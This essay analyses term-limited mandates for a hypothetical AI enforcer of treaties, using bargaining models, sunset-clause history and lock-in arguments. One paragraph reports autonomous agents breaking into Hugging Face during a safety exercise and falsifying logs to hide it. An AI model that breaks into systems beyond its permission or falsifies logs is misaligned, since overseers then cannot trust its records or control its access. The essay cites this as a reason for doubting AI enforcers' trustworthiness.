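# Term-Limited Mandates for an AI Enforcer of International Agreements

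## AI enforcers of treaties and mandates that expire

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the parties to an international agreement authorize to detect violations and apply agreed sanctions. Its mandate is the legal authority the parties give it, including its powers and limits. A term-limited mandate lasts for a fixed term and ends unless the parties renew it. No state has built or authorized an AI enforcer. The idea comes from writing on how advanced AI might change relations between rival powers. The case for it rests on arguments drawn from bargaining theory in political science, proposals for systems that do not yet exist, and comparisons with human institutions whose powers expire.

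### The commitment problem

Courts enforce contracts between companies, but no comparable body enforces agreements between great powers. Either side can break its word when it benefits from doing so, so the other side discounts the promise from the start. A state cannot bind its future self, which political scientists call the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI programs, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold. Game theorists add that adversaries believe this because keeping the promise would still be the rational choice when the time came.

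An example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. States A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to whichever state holds it in the end, ignoring what the land yields each year. War would settle the dispute permanently, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. This year B would win with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to B and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to A. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 55 for B and 45 for A. But A is growing fast, and by next year B's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2. War will then be worth only 10 to B, so A can reopen the bargain and demand the other 90. B can therefore expect only 10 from the split, even if A promises to respect it. B does better to fight this year, which leaves A with 30 instead of 45.

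Both states in the example have all the relevant information, and both would prefer the split. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell for the general result that a shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides know everything relevant. When a declining state fights a rising one while it still can, this is often called the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Xi Jinping asks whether China and the United States can overcome it in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

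States have partial remedies. A government can commit itself, for instance, by making a promise so publicly that breaking it would damage its reputation at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough when advanced AI is at stake. The damage has to outweigh what even an aggressive government would expect to gain from breaking the promise, and a state with a commanding lead in AI might expect to gain enormously. Patell and Guest also describe what they call the type shift problem. Standard models of signaling assume that a state's intentions stay constant, but real governments change their personnel and their minds, so a rival can infer little from a sincere promise today about the people who will hold power later.

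### What an AI enforcer would do

In the example, A gains 45 by reopening the split. An outside body that catches the breach 90% of the time makes A's promise credible if its sanction reduces A's payoff by more than 50, since 0.9 × 50 = 45. An AI enforcer would gather evidence, including secret records that a state would never show its rival, compare it with the treaty's terms, decide whether a breach had occurred, and carry out the sanction. The sanction might be as mild as suspending a trade benefit, but in the most ambitious versions the enforcer controls weapons.

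Some writers expect states to accept even that. They start from the waste in the example, where rival powers pay for armies they would rather not need, and argue that almost every war leaves both sides worse off than some settlement they could have reached beforehand. Within a country, the state enforces bargains between its citizens. Groups of states have occasionally built an enforcer over themselves. The American states did so when they handed their military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union did so in part. Rival great powers have never found a global institution they would trust with the same role. These writers think an AI system could offer strong guarantees that it will keep following a given set of rules, which no human institution can do.

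For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct and verify such a deal, and leaders must trust them. Verification is hard because inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. One side might also subtly sabotage an enforcer that both sides train together, and every check needs a further check. The usual reply is that verification only has to be good enough, and that AI allows methods that are not possible with human officials, such as training the enforcer jointly, inspecting each other's systems and holding the weights in joint custody. As for trust, leaders whose armies and economies already run on AI would hear the case for the deal from systems they rely on every day. The deal also only has to be better than the alternative, which might be a preemptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

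All of this is openly speculative, and events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that an AI enforcer could be trusted. The US-funded broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported in October that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An enforcer's logs would be the evidence for punishing a state, so a tendency to falsify them would disqualify it. As the stakes rise, a government may also become so afraid of losing that it strikes before any deal is ready, and nobody has shown that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises that fear.

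### Treaty-following AI

Another proposal does without a central enforcer. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article on agreements about advanced AI, describes AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps without detailed instruction) that loyally carry out their principals' orders but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The article calls a treaty that serves as the reference text for such agents an AI-guiding treaty. If an officer ordered a treaty-following agent to attack a network that the treaty protects, the agent would refuse, preventing the breach. An AI enforcer, by contrast, imposes a penalty from outside after a breach.

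The article proposes this design to address three obstacles. Monitoring compliance with an AI treaty may expose military or commercial secrets; a state that leads in AI may promise to share the benefits and later stop; and a state's agents may exploit loopholes in the text, with or without orders. The agents would not become legal persons, and the deploying state would be responsible for their actions under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The agents would interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or by special rules accompanied by a tribunal.

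The design cannot by itself stop a government from cheating by other means. The article concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private actors aside, and a state could also assign the forbidden task to human staff or to agents without the constraint. The other parties would still have to detect this and respond, so treaty-following agents reduce an enforcer's work without replacing it. They are, however, much easier to retire than an enforcer with power over the parties themselves, because each state's agents simply stop treating an AI-guiding treaty as a limit when it ends.

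### The dilemma, and the sunset clause

An enforcer that a party can easily stop deters little. Suppose A has an even chance of getting the enforcer switched off before the sanction is imposed. To deter A, the sanction must now exceed 100, the value of the entire territory, because a sanction of 100 gives A an expected loss of only 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If A can switch the enforcer off at will, no sanction is large enough to deter it.

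An enforcer that nobody can stop avoids this weakness, but its faults may then be permanent. It might misread the treaty or have a flaw that its builders missed. It might also work as intended but enforce a settlement that has become unjust, since any settlement reflects who held power when it was signed. Those who expect states to accept AI enforcement tend to think the parties would want to rule out military power forever, which makes every design mistake more serious.

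A sunset clause, which ends a law or mandate on a set date unless the responsible body renews it, offers a way between the two. For example, the parties to an agreement could set a five-year term for an AI enforcer when they sign. During the term, no single party could halt the enforcer merely because it disliked a ruling. Before the term ended, the parties would decide whether to extend the mandate for another term, which is known as reauthorization or renewal. If they declined or failed to decide in time, the mandate would lapse and the enforcer would lose its authority.

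Legislatures have long put expiry dates on powers they feared could fall into the wrong hands. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. The Federalists passed the Sedition Act and used it against the opposition, but they set it to expire with President John Adams's term so that a successor could not use it against them. Sunset clauses have also ended powers in practice. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 expired in 2004, and several surveillance powers under the USA PATRIOT Act lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not complete an extension in time.

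Temporary authority may also be enough for states to reassure each other. Patell and Guest observe that a rival who expects to catch up may need American restraint to last only until the strategic situation changes, rather than indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill has also proposed temporary commitments. However, a party can time a violation so that the sanction would fall after the enforcer's mandate has ended.

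Treaties provide several other ways to correct or stop an institution, and these differ from expiry mainly in what happens when the parties do nothing.

| Device | What sets it off | Effect on the mandate | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry under a sunset clause | A date in the treaty | The enforcer's authority ends | The mandate lapses |
| Review conference | A scheduled meeting of the parties | None, unless the parties agree on a change | The mandate continues |
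| Amendment | Agreement among the parties | Its terms change | The mandate continues as it was |
| Withdrawal | Notice from one party | It ceases to bind that party | The mandate continues for all |
| Emergency shutdown | A fault or immediate danger | None; only the machine stops | The enforcer keeps running |

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is an example of the weakness of review. In November 2026, procedural disagreements prevented its Seventh Review Conference from reviewing how states had implemented it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention remains in force, but the same deadlock would have ended a mandate with a sunset clause if that meeting had been the last chance to renew it.

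An emergency shutdown is easy to confuse with the lapse of a mandate because both should leave the enforcer idle. The enforcer keeps its authority after a shutdown, and an operator may be able to restart it without a new decision by the parties. When the mandate lapses, that authority ends, but an enforcer that still holds its access codes and weapons can physically continue unless someone has arranged for it to stop.

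### Where things stand in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but they have agreed on little that anyone could enforce. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session was part of September's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

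After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Such a channel might one day give an enforcer information, but it has no power to determine that a breach has occurred or to punish one.

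Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi made a more general call to keep AI under human control. If the two governments mean what Bessent described,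 they have ruled out an enforcer that launches major military sanctions on its own, but not one that monitors or applies economic penalties. Trump's stated opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, also reported by VOA, is a broader obstacle because it would count against almost any international body with power over American AI.

Multilateral talks have not produced a binding limit either. The review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with a two-year mandate for government experts, but only to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus, as Khaama Press explained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

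The United States and China already manage one expiring commitment, a trade truce. They extended it by two months at the September summit, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The truce now runs until January 10, 2027, and the leaders expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

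## Deciding whether the enforcer's authority should expire

Human institutions usually change over time, even when their founders set no end date. Officials retire, their successors hold other views, and governments lose interest and stop funding them. An AI enforcer might have none of these weaknesses, so a mistake in its design could last far longer than one in a human court or inspectorate. The cases for and against an expiry date both rest on argument, treaty texts and invented examples.

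### Why an AI enforcer might not fade away

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the worry in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that keep to a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One of their sample goals is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the job of an AI enforcer.

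Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written treaty leaves gaps because nobody can ask its drafters about a weapon they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed the treaty with the drafters at length could rule on the new weapon much as they would have. The institution would store copies of that system in many places and compare them. If random damage affects each copy independently, the chance that it alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

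The institution would also have to stay loyal to the goal while its AI systems learned new things, which might shift their values. For a novel or high-stakes question, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and take a majority vote. Finally, the institution would have to survive attack. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have set it up and armed it.

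They compare this with how past regimes fell or changed course. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war. Other regimes changed when a leader died, when a new technology spread new values, or when soldiers joined a rebellion. An institution with overwhelming force and an automated staff would have no stronger neighbour, no succession and no soldiers who might mutiny.

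These arguments concern what would be feasible, and the paper only briefly discusses how likely anyone is to do it. The paper treats the arguments about storage and defence as solid but is less sure about loyalty, because it cannot rule out every source of drift. The scenario also requires an enforcer with dominant force. If an enforcer could only suspend trade benefits, its power would end as soon as the parties ignored its rulings. The danger of a permanent mistake therefore grows with the power the parties give it. If AI systems do drift, the parties need a way to end the mandate, because the enforcer may stop applying the treaty they signed.

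Finnveden and his co-authors do not consider stability bad in itself. They suggest an institution might resist every change except those from a few sources its founders endorse, such as a democratic vote. A term-limited enforcer could work this way, with the parties' decision on renewal as the endorsed source of change.

### Reauthorization and the burden of acting

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares an AGI-enforced constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and treating their views on the US Constitution as decisive. As a remedy, he proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that every major new law or institution carry a clause requiring people to reauthorize it after some period. The period could be measured in calendar time (his example is 20 years) or in what he calls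 subjective time, where the law would end after computers had done a certain amount of computation.

The computational clock makes sense if AI speeds up history. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that AGI could think much faster than people, so a single year might bring as many upheavals as several decades do now. An enforcer with a 20-year term would then end up applying rules written for a world that had long since changed. A term limited by computation would end sooner in a fast-changing period. It would be harder to administer than a term measured in years, though, because the parties would have to agree on how much computation the world had done.

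MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where people are not yet wise enough to know the right decision. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and, possibly, the governance of a project to build AGI. An AI enforcer, which he does not list, also fits this description, since nobody has experience of operating one. He also argues that a temporary arrangement can be easier to join, as with the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. He warns that none of the essay's proposals has been deeply vetted and that many may prove misguided.

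A sunset clause matters mainly because it changes who has to act. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the relevant rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 54, the parties can end a treaty in the way its text provides, or at any time if they all consent. If the text has no provision for ending or leaving the treaty, Article 56 bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. According to Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, most international agreements include procedures for ending the relationship, and at least 13 articles of the Vienna Convention supply rules for those that do not.

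Suppose states A and B, the rivals over territory in the earlier example, give their enforcer a permanent mandate that they can end only by joint consent. The enforcer turns out to misread a clause in B's favour. A asks to end the mandate, B refuses, and the faulty rulings continue. If the mandate instead runs for five years and both states must renew it, A can let it lapse by withholding consent. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to agree to fix the enforcer before the term ends.

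However, A has the same power when the enforcer works perfectly and A merely wants to act without constraint. Expiry moves the veto from the party that likes the existing arrangement to the party that dislikes it, whatever the reason. It is a good rule if faults in the enforcer are a greater danger than a party that wants to escape its promises, and a bad one otherwise.

### Jefferson and Madison on expiring laws

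Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to Madison that constitutions and laws should expire automatically. He held that the earth belongs to the living generation, so no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, he wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer "is an act of force and not of right". He based the figure on mortality tables, which implied that about half of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead 19 years later.

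He also anticipated the objection that a later generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He thought repeal was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and the checks built into every legislature obstruct it, so he considered a law of limited duration more manageable than one that had to be repealed.

Madison answered in February 1790 that a law's approaching expiry would unsettle everything that depended on it. Most property rights depend on legislation, so owners could not know whether their rights would survive, and people would have less reason to work steadily. Those who wanted to revive the old arrangements would struggle violently with those who wanted to remake them. A late renewal could leave the country without a government. Madison preferred to treat the living as consenting if they had not objected, which in practice makes continuation the default.

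Jefferson's argument that one generation should not bind the next applies poorly to treaties, because the parties are states, which have no fixed lifespan. His argument that laws should expire because they are hard to repeal applies well, since a single government can block the repeal of a treaty that needs everyone's consent, while a legislature can usually repeal a law by majority vote.

Madison's objection becomes more serious when the law is an enforcer's mandate, because a state's security may depend on it. B may have disbanded part of its army because the enforcer protects the border. If B then doubts that A will renew the mandate, it must start rebuilding well before the expiry date, since an army takes years to train and equip. A sees the rebuilding but cannot tell whether B is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so the two states may be close to war before the mandate ends.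 This problem is much smaller if the enforcer only suspends trade benefits, since a company can adapt to a new tariff faster than a state can raise an army.

### A fixed term in a proposed AI agreement

Finke has examined expiry in more detail for a different kind of treaty. His treaty has no AI enforcer, and it limits AI development by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that the NATO members and China sign, while some countries with weaker AI industries do not. Other writers have proposed that signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but he assumes no such system exists. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

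He asks when the signatories should raise the cap, and calls any rule for deciding this a relaxation condition. He looked for examples to follow in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, but none of them contains specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

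Finke judges each possible condition by its accuracy, its effect on sovereignty, its verifiability and its precedent, in that order of importance. A condition is accurate if the parties meet it only when they have dealt with the danger, even if companies try to satisfy it in letter alone. It should also leave states enough sovereignty, above all a plausible way out. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether the parties have met it, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

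| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
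| Leaving the condition to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments and are not based on measurements. A fixed time limit scores high on the two standards that Finke ranks lowest, but it is not enough because it scores low on accuracy. The date arrives whether or not AI has become safe to develop. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but how to measure it is an open problem. An expert council might weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. If the rule depended on an absence of incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

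Finke therefore suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke has the parties decide on the conditions because an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict. Any party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He includes this exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement catches up, and four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

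Finke also warns that if AI developers felt confident that the parties would not renew the cap, they could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. The risk would then jump when the cap ended, and the parties might have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known end date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to press governments about renewal.

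Both warnings apply to an AI enforcer, although generals as well as developers would be preparing for the end. A state could stockpile weapons components that the treaty allows and assemble them the day after the mandate lapses. His low mark for accuracy applies less directly. In his agreement the limit itself ends on the date, whereas the parties to an enforced treaty can let the enforcer's mandate lapse and remain bound by the treaty. They might then appoint a better enforcer or return to enforcing the terms themselves. Keeping the treaty in force helps little, however, if a party complied only because it feared the enforcer.

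### The case for a permanent mandate

"Freeing Thucydides" argues that rival powers could escape the Thucydides trap by accepting an AI enforcer. This argument favours a permanent settlement. In the territorial dispute between A and B, B could get 50 by fighting this year and 55 from a peaceful split, but only 10 if A grew stronger and reopened the bargain next year. If the enforcer's mandate ends next year and the parties renew it permanently with probability r, B can expect 55r + 10(1 − r) from the split. This exceeds 50 only if r is greater than 8/9, so B will fight now unless it is about 89% sure of renewal.

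B has little reason for such confidence if A must consent to renewal, because A would hold 45 after a renewal but could demand 90 after a lapse. A could offer B a larger share at the start to make up for the risk, but no share of a temporary settlement will be enough if B is sure that A will refuse to renew. A term-limited enforcer can help rivals through a temporary imbalance, such as the one Patell and Guest discuss, in which a rival expects to catch up. It cannot by itself protect a state in permanent decline from a partner that will soon be free to refuse renewal.

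Uncertainty about who will win gives states another reason to bind themselves early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. If 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both countries would much rather split the resources and hold 5,000 each.

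The two countries together need only 200 units to be as well off as under the gamble, which leaves a gain of 9,800. That gain shrinks as one side pulls ahead. It is 6,016 units at odds of 9 to 1 and only 879 at 99 to 1, when the leader will accept no less than about 91% of the total. Once the outcome is certain, the winner has no reason to share. The odds could also move back towards even, but the gain still falls on average, because a shift away from even odds reduces it more than an equal shift towards them increases it.

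Forethought's paper nevertheless discusses an expiry date as a way to make such a deal modest enough to sign. The first agreement might cover only the resources that the parties expect to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if leaders misjudge the terms or do not yet trust the AI advice they are getting. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and this provision arguably made the treaty possible. But if one party has become stronger by the time of the new talks, the new terms will favour it. Both parties can foresee this, so they might race for the better bargaining position and wreck the original deal before it expires.

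The paper does not calculate how much a country loses from an expiry date, but the same formulas give a rough estimate. Suppose the countries share the resources equally for one term. By the end of the term, the odds have moved to 9 to 1 in favour of one of them, with each equally likely to be the one ahead. They then renew the deal and divide the remaining gain equally, so that the stronger country holds about 6,990 units and the weaker about 3,010. A country that does not yet know which it will be values this prospect as highly as a guaranteed 4,590 units, compared with the 5,000 it would have received from a permanent equal split. If the odds move to 99 to 1 instead, the shares become about 9,560 and 440, and the prospect is worth about 2,050.

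In the 9-to-1 case, a one-in-ten chance that the renewal talks collapse and the race resumes also lowers the value, from 4,590 to about 3,130. All these figures are still far above the 100 units that each country could expect with no deal, but they ignore any racing during the term, which could reduce the benefit much further. On these assumptions, a permanent deal is best, but if the parties refuse to sign one, a temporary deal is still much better than none.

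GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on the legal side of this problem, explains why states might refuse. The larger the changes people expect from advanced AI, the more an early agreement matters. But it is also harder to write, because nobody knows what the transition will bring.

### A draft treaty with reviews but no expiry

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban building AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely, which might take decades. It provides for a review conference every three years, but its duration is unlimited, whatever happens at the reviews. Scher and colleagues chose the three-year interval because AI changes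 quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could amend the text by consensus, so either government could block a change. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter, because under its Article XIV an objection from any party defeats an amendment. Its duration clause, Article XV, also sets no end date.

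A state may withdraw from either version on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it, including through sabotage and military strikes, if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's departure might start a race that others would join. They acknowledge that an unlimited treaty can still fail. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019.

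The case for permanence depends on harm that nobody could undo. If a ban on superintelligence lapsed for a few months and someone built it, renewing the ban afterwards would be useless. This is a strong reason to keep the ban in force, but a weaker reason to give one enforcer a permanent mandate. States and a technical body enforce MIRI's treaty, so governments can replace the people who do the work. An AI enforcer with weapons might be much harder to replace. The parties could leave the ban without an expiry date and reauthorize the AI enforcer separately, provided human inspectors or a successor system were ready to take over the day its mandate lapsed.

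### When expiry is worth its cost

Whether to set an expiry date depends first on how else the parties could correct the enforcer. If a majority could amend its rules or dismiss it, a sunset clause would add little and would still cause the unrest that Madison described. A sunset clause is most useful where every change needs unanimous consent and a fault is likely to benefit one of the parties, because that party would otherwise block any correction indefinitely. Before setting a date, the parties should also expect to learn something about the enforcer during the term. Finke's five years have a purpose because an organisation spends them working out what the next decision should depend on. Without such work, the parties would know little more about the enforcer at renewal than at the start, and the vote would mostly reflect which of them had become stronger.

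Each party whose consent is needed must also expect to prefer renewal to a lapse, at least while the enforcer works well. Two states that trade heavily with each other and remain roughly equal in power may meet this condition. A declining state and a rising one probably do not, unless the enforcer also protects the rising state from something it fears.

The remaining condition is that the parties can survive a gap in enforcement. A few months without penalties for breaking a trade agreement would cost money that the parties could later recover. The same gap in a ban on superintelligence, or between states that had given up their armies, might be fatal. An enforcer that replaces national armies is therefore the hardest case, because a permanent mistake and a lapse at the wrong time would both be disastrous. If the parties want its mandate to expire, they have to keep enough of their own forces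 to defend themselves after a lapse, which reduces the saving that made the enforcer attractive.

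## Estimating how much deterrence is lost before a renewal date

The deterrence lost to violations timed around the expiry date depends mainly on how long punishment takes and how likely the parties are to renew the mandate. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine. Laboratory experiments and the history of the Iran nuclear deal give some evidence of how people and governments behave when they know an arrangement will end, though none of it involves an AI enforcer.

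### The exposed period

As in the territorial dispute between A and B, a state complies when the expected sanction is larger than its gain from a breach, or pS > g. Here g is the gain, p is the probability that the enforcer catches the violation, and S is the loss the sanction imposes. With g = 50, p = 0.8 and S = 100, the expected sanction is 80 and the state complies.

Punishment takes time, however, because the enforcer has to notice the violation, collect evidence, hear the accused state's reply and impose the sanction. If this takes L months, the enforcer can punish a violation before the mandate expires only if more than L months of the term remain. It can punish a later violation only if the parties renew the mandate and the renewed mandate covers earlier offences. If the chance of renewal is q, the expected sanction falls to qpS in the last L months, called the exposed period, and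 the state complies only when qpS is greater than g.

In the example, q × 80 must exceed 50, so the state complies only if it thinks the chance of renewal is above 0.625. At q = 0.7 the expected sanction is 56, which is enough, but at q = 0.5 it is 40, and the state violates. The parties could make up for doubtful renewal with a heavier sanction, but S would have to exceed 125 at q = 0.5 and 250 at q = 0.25. If everyone knows the mandate will lapse, q is 0 and no sanction is large enough. Better detection also helps, but with the original sanction, even an enforcer that caught every violation would need q to be above 0.5.

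The length of the exposed period depends on how quickly the enforcer reaches a ruling. In a 36-month term, an enforcer that needs nine months to rule leaves 25% of the term exposed, while one that needs one month leaves about 3%. Speed is therefore an advantage of an AI enforcer over a human tribunal, provided the AI can reach sound rulings that quickly.

These percentages assume that the whole sanction falls at once, but the losses from a trade suspension build up over time. Suppose the violator loses 5 a month for 20 months, again 100 in total, and everyone expects the mandate to lapse. The violator then loses 5 a month only until the mandate expires. To deter it, the suspension must run for more than 12.5 months before then, since 0.8 × 5 × 12.5 = 50. The exposed period is now 21.5 months with the slow enforcer and 13.5 months with the fast one, or about 60% and 38% of the term. A faster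 enforcer therefore helps much less when the losses from a sanction take a long time to build up.

The chance of renewal may also depend on whether the state has cheated. Suppose another term would be worth 60 to state A, and the parties cannot renew without A's consent. If A has not cheated, it votes for renewal. If it has committed a violation during the exposed period, renewal also brings an expected sanction of 80, so A votes against it and the mandate lapses before the enforcer can impose the sanction. An estimate of q based on A's public support for the enforcer would then be far too high. The parties can avoid this problem by renewing early, before the exposed period begins.

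### What a faster enforcer cannot fix

An enforcer can punish only what the treaty forbids, so it could not stop the lawful preparation for the end of a cap that Finke warned about. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre for frontier AI takes 12 months. If the treaty limits training but not construction, a company could start building one a year before the cap expires and begin training the day after expiry. Because this would break no rule, the chance of punishment would be zero however fast the enforcer worked.

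Many such preparations, such as building a data centre, have innocent uses, so if the parties banned them too, the enforcer would have to judge each builder's intent. A broad ban would also place a greater burden on the parties in years when nobody was planning to exploit the expiry date.

Secret projects pose a different problem, because L in the model begins when the violation does, and the enforcer may take a long time to notice it. Suppose a state starts a forbidden weapons project that will be ready on the expiry date. The enforcer has a 5% chance of discovering it each month and punishes at once when it does. If the project starts 24 months before expiry, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. With S = 100 and g = 50, that is enough to deter the state. If the project starts 12 months before expiry, the chance is 46%, and the state goes ahead. With these numbers,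 a state that expects the mandate to lapse is undeterred for roughly the last 13 months, even though punishment immediately follows discovery.

Faster processing of evidence would barely change this result. To change it much, the enforcer would need more inspectors, sensors or informants, and how many it can have depends on how much access the parties allow. A state that plans to hide a project has a reason to bargain for less access in the last years of a term.

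### Backward induction

The model treats each state's decision separately. When states deal with each other repeatedly, a known end date can also undermine cooperation long before it arrives. Game theorists explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports an experiment using a version in which each player earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the other player 10. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

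Suppose the same two players meet for exactly four rounds. In round four, both defect because no later rounds remain in which cooperation could be returned. In round three, both already know this will happen, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to rounds two and one. This argument from the last round back to the first is called backward induction, and it implies that two rational players who each know that the other is rational never cooperate.

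The argument fails when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after each round there is a three-in-four chance of another, which gives four rounds on average. Two players who cooperate as long as the other does can each expect 4 × 65 = 260 points. A player who defects from the start can expect 100 points in the first round and 35 in each of the other three, or 205 in total, so cooperating is better. If the chance of another round is only one in two, there are two rounds on average, and a player can expect 130 points from cooperating and 135 from defecting. The break-even chance is about 0.54.

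This is why an uncertain renewal weakens deterrence less than a certain end does. A 75% chance of renewal leaves something to lose, as q above 0.625 did in the model of the exposed period. A fixed final date removes that potential loss, and everyone can work out the consequences in advance.

An AI enforcer should keep the unravelling from reaching back to the first month. In the game, the only punishment for defecting is that the other player stops cooperating. Under an enforced treaty, a third party imposes the sanction, and it will do so in month 20 of a 36-month term even if everyone expects cheating from month 27. The unravelling then stops where the exposed period begins. But the enforcer may still rely on goodwill for some of what it needs, such as intelligence that governments volunteer or access beyond the treaty's minimum. If governments cut back that help because they expect the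 arrangement to end, p falls well before the exposed period.

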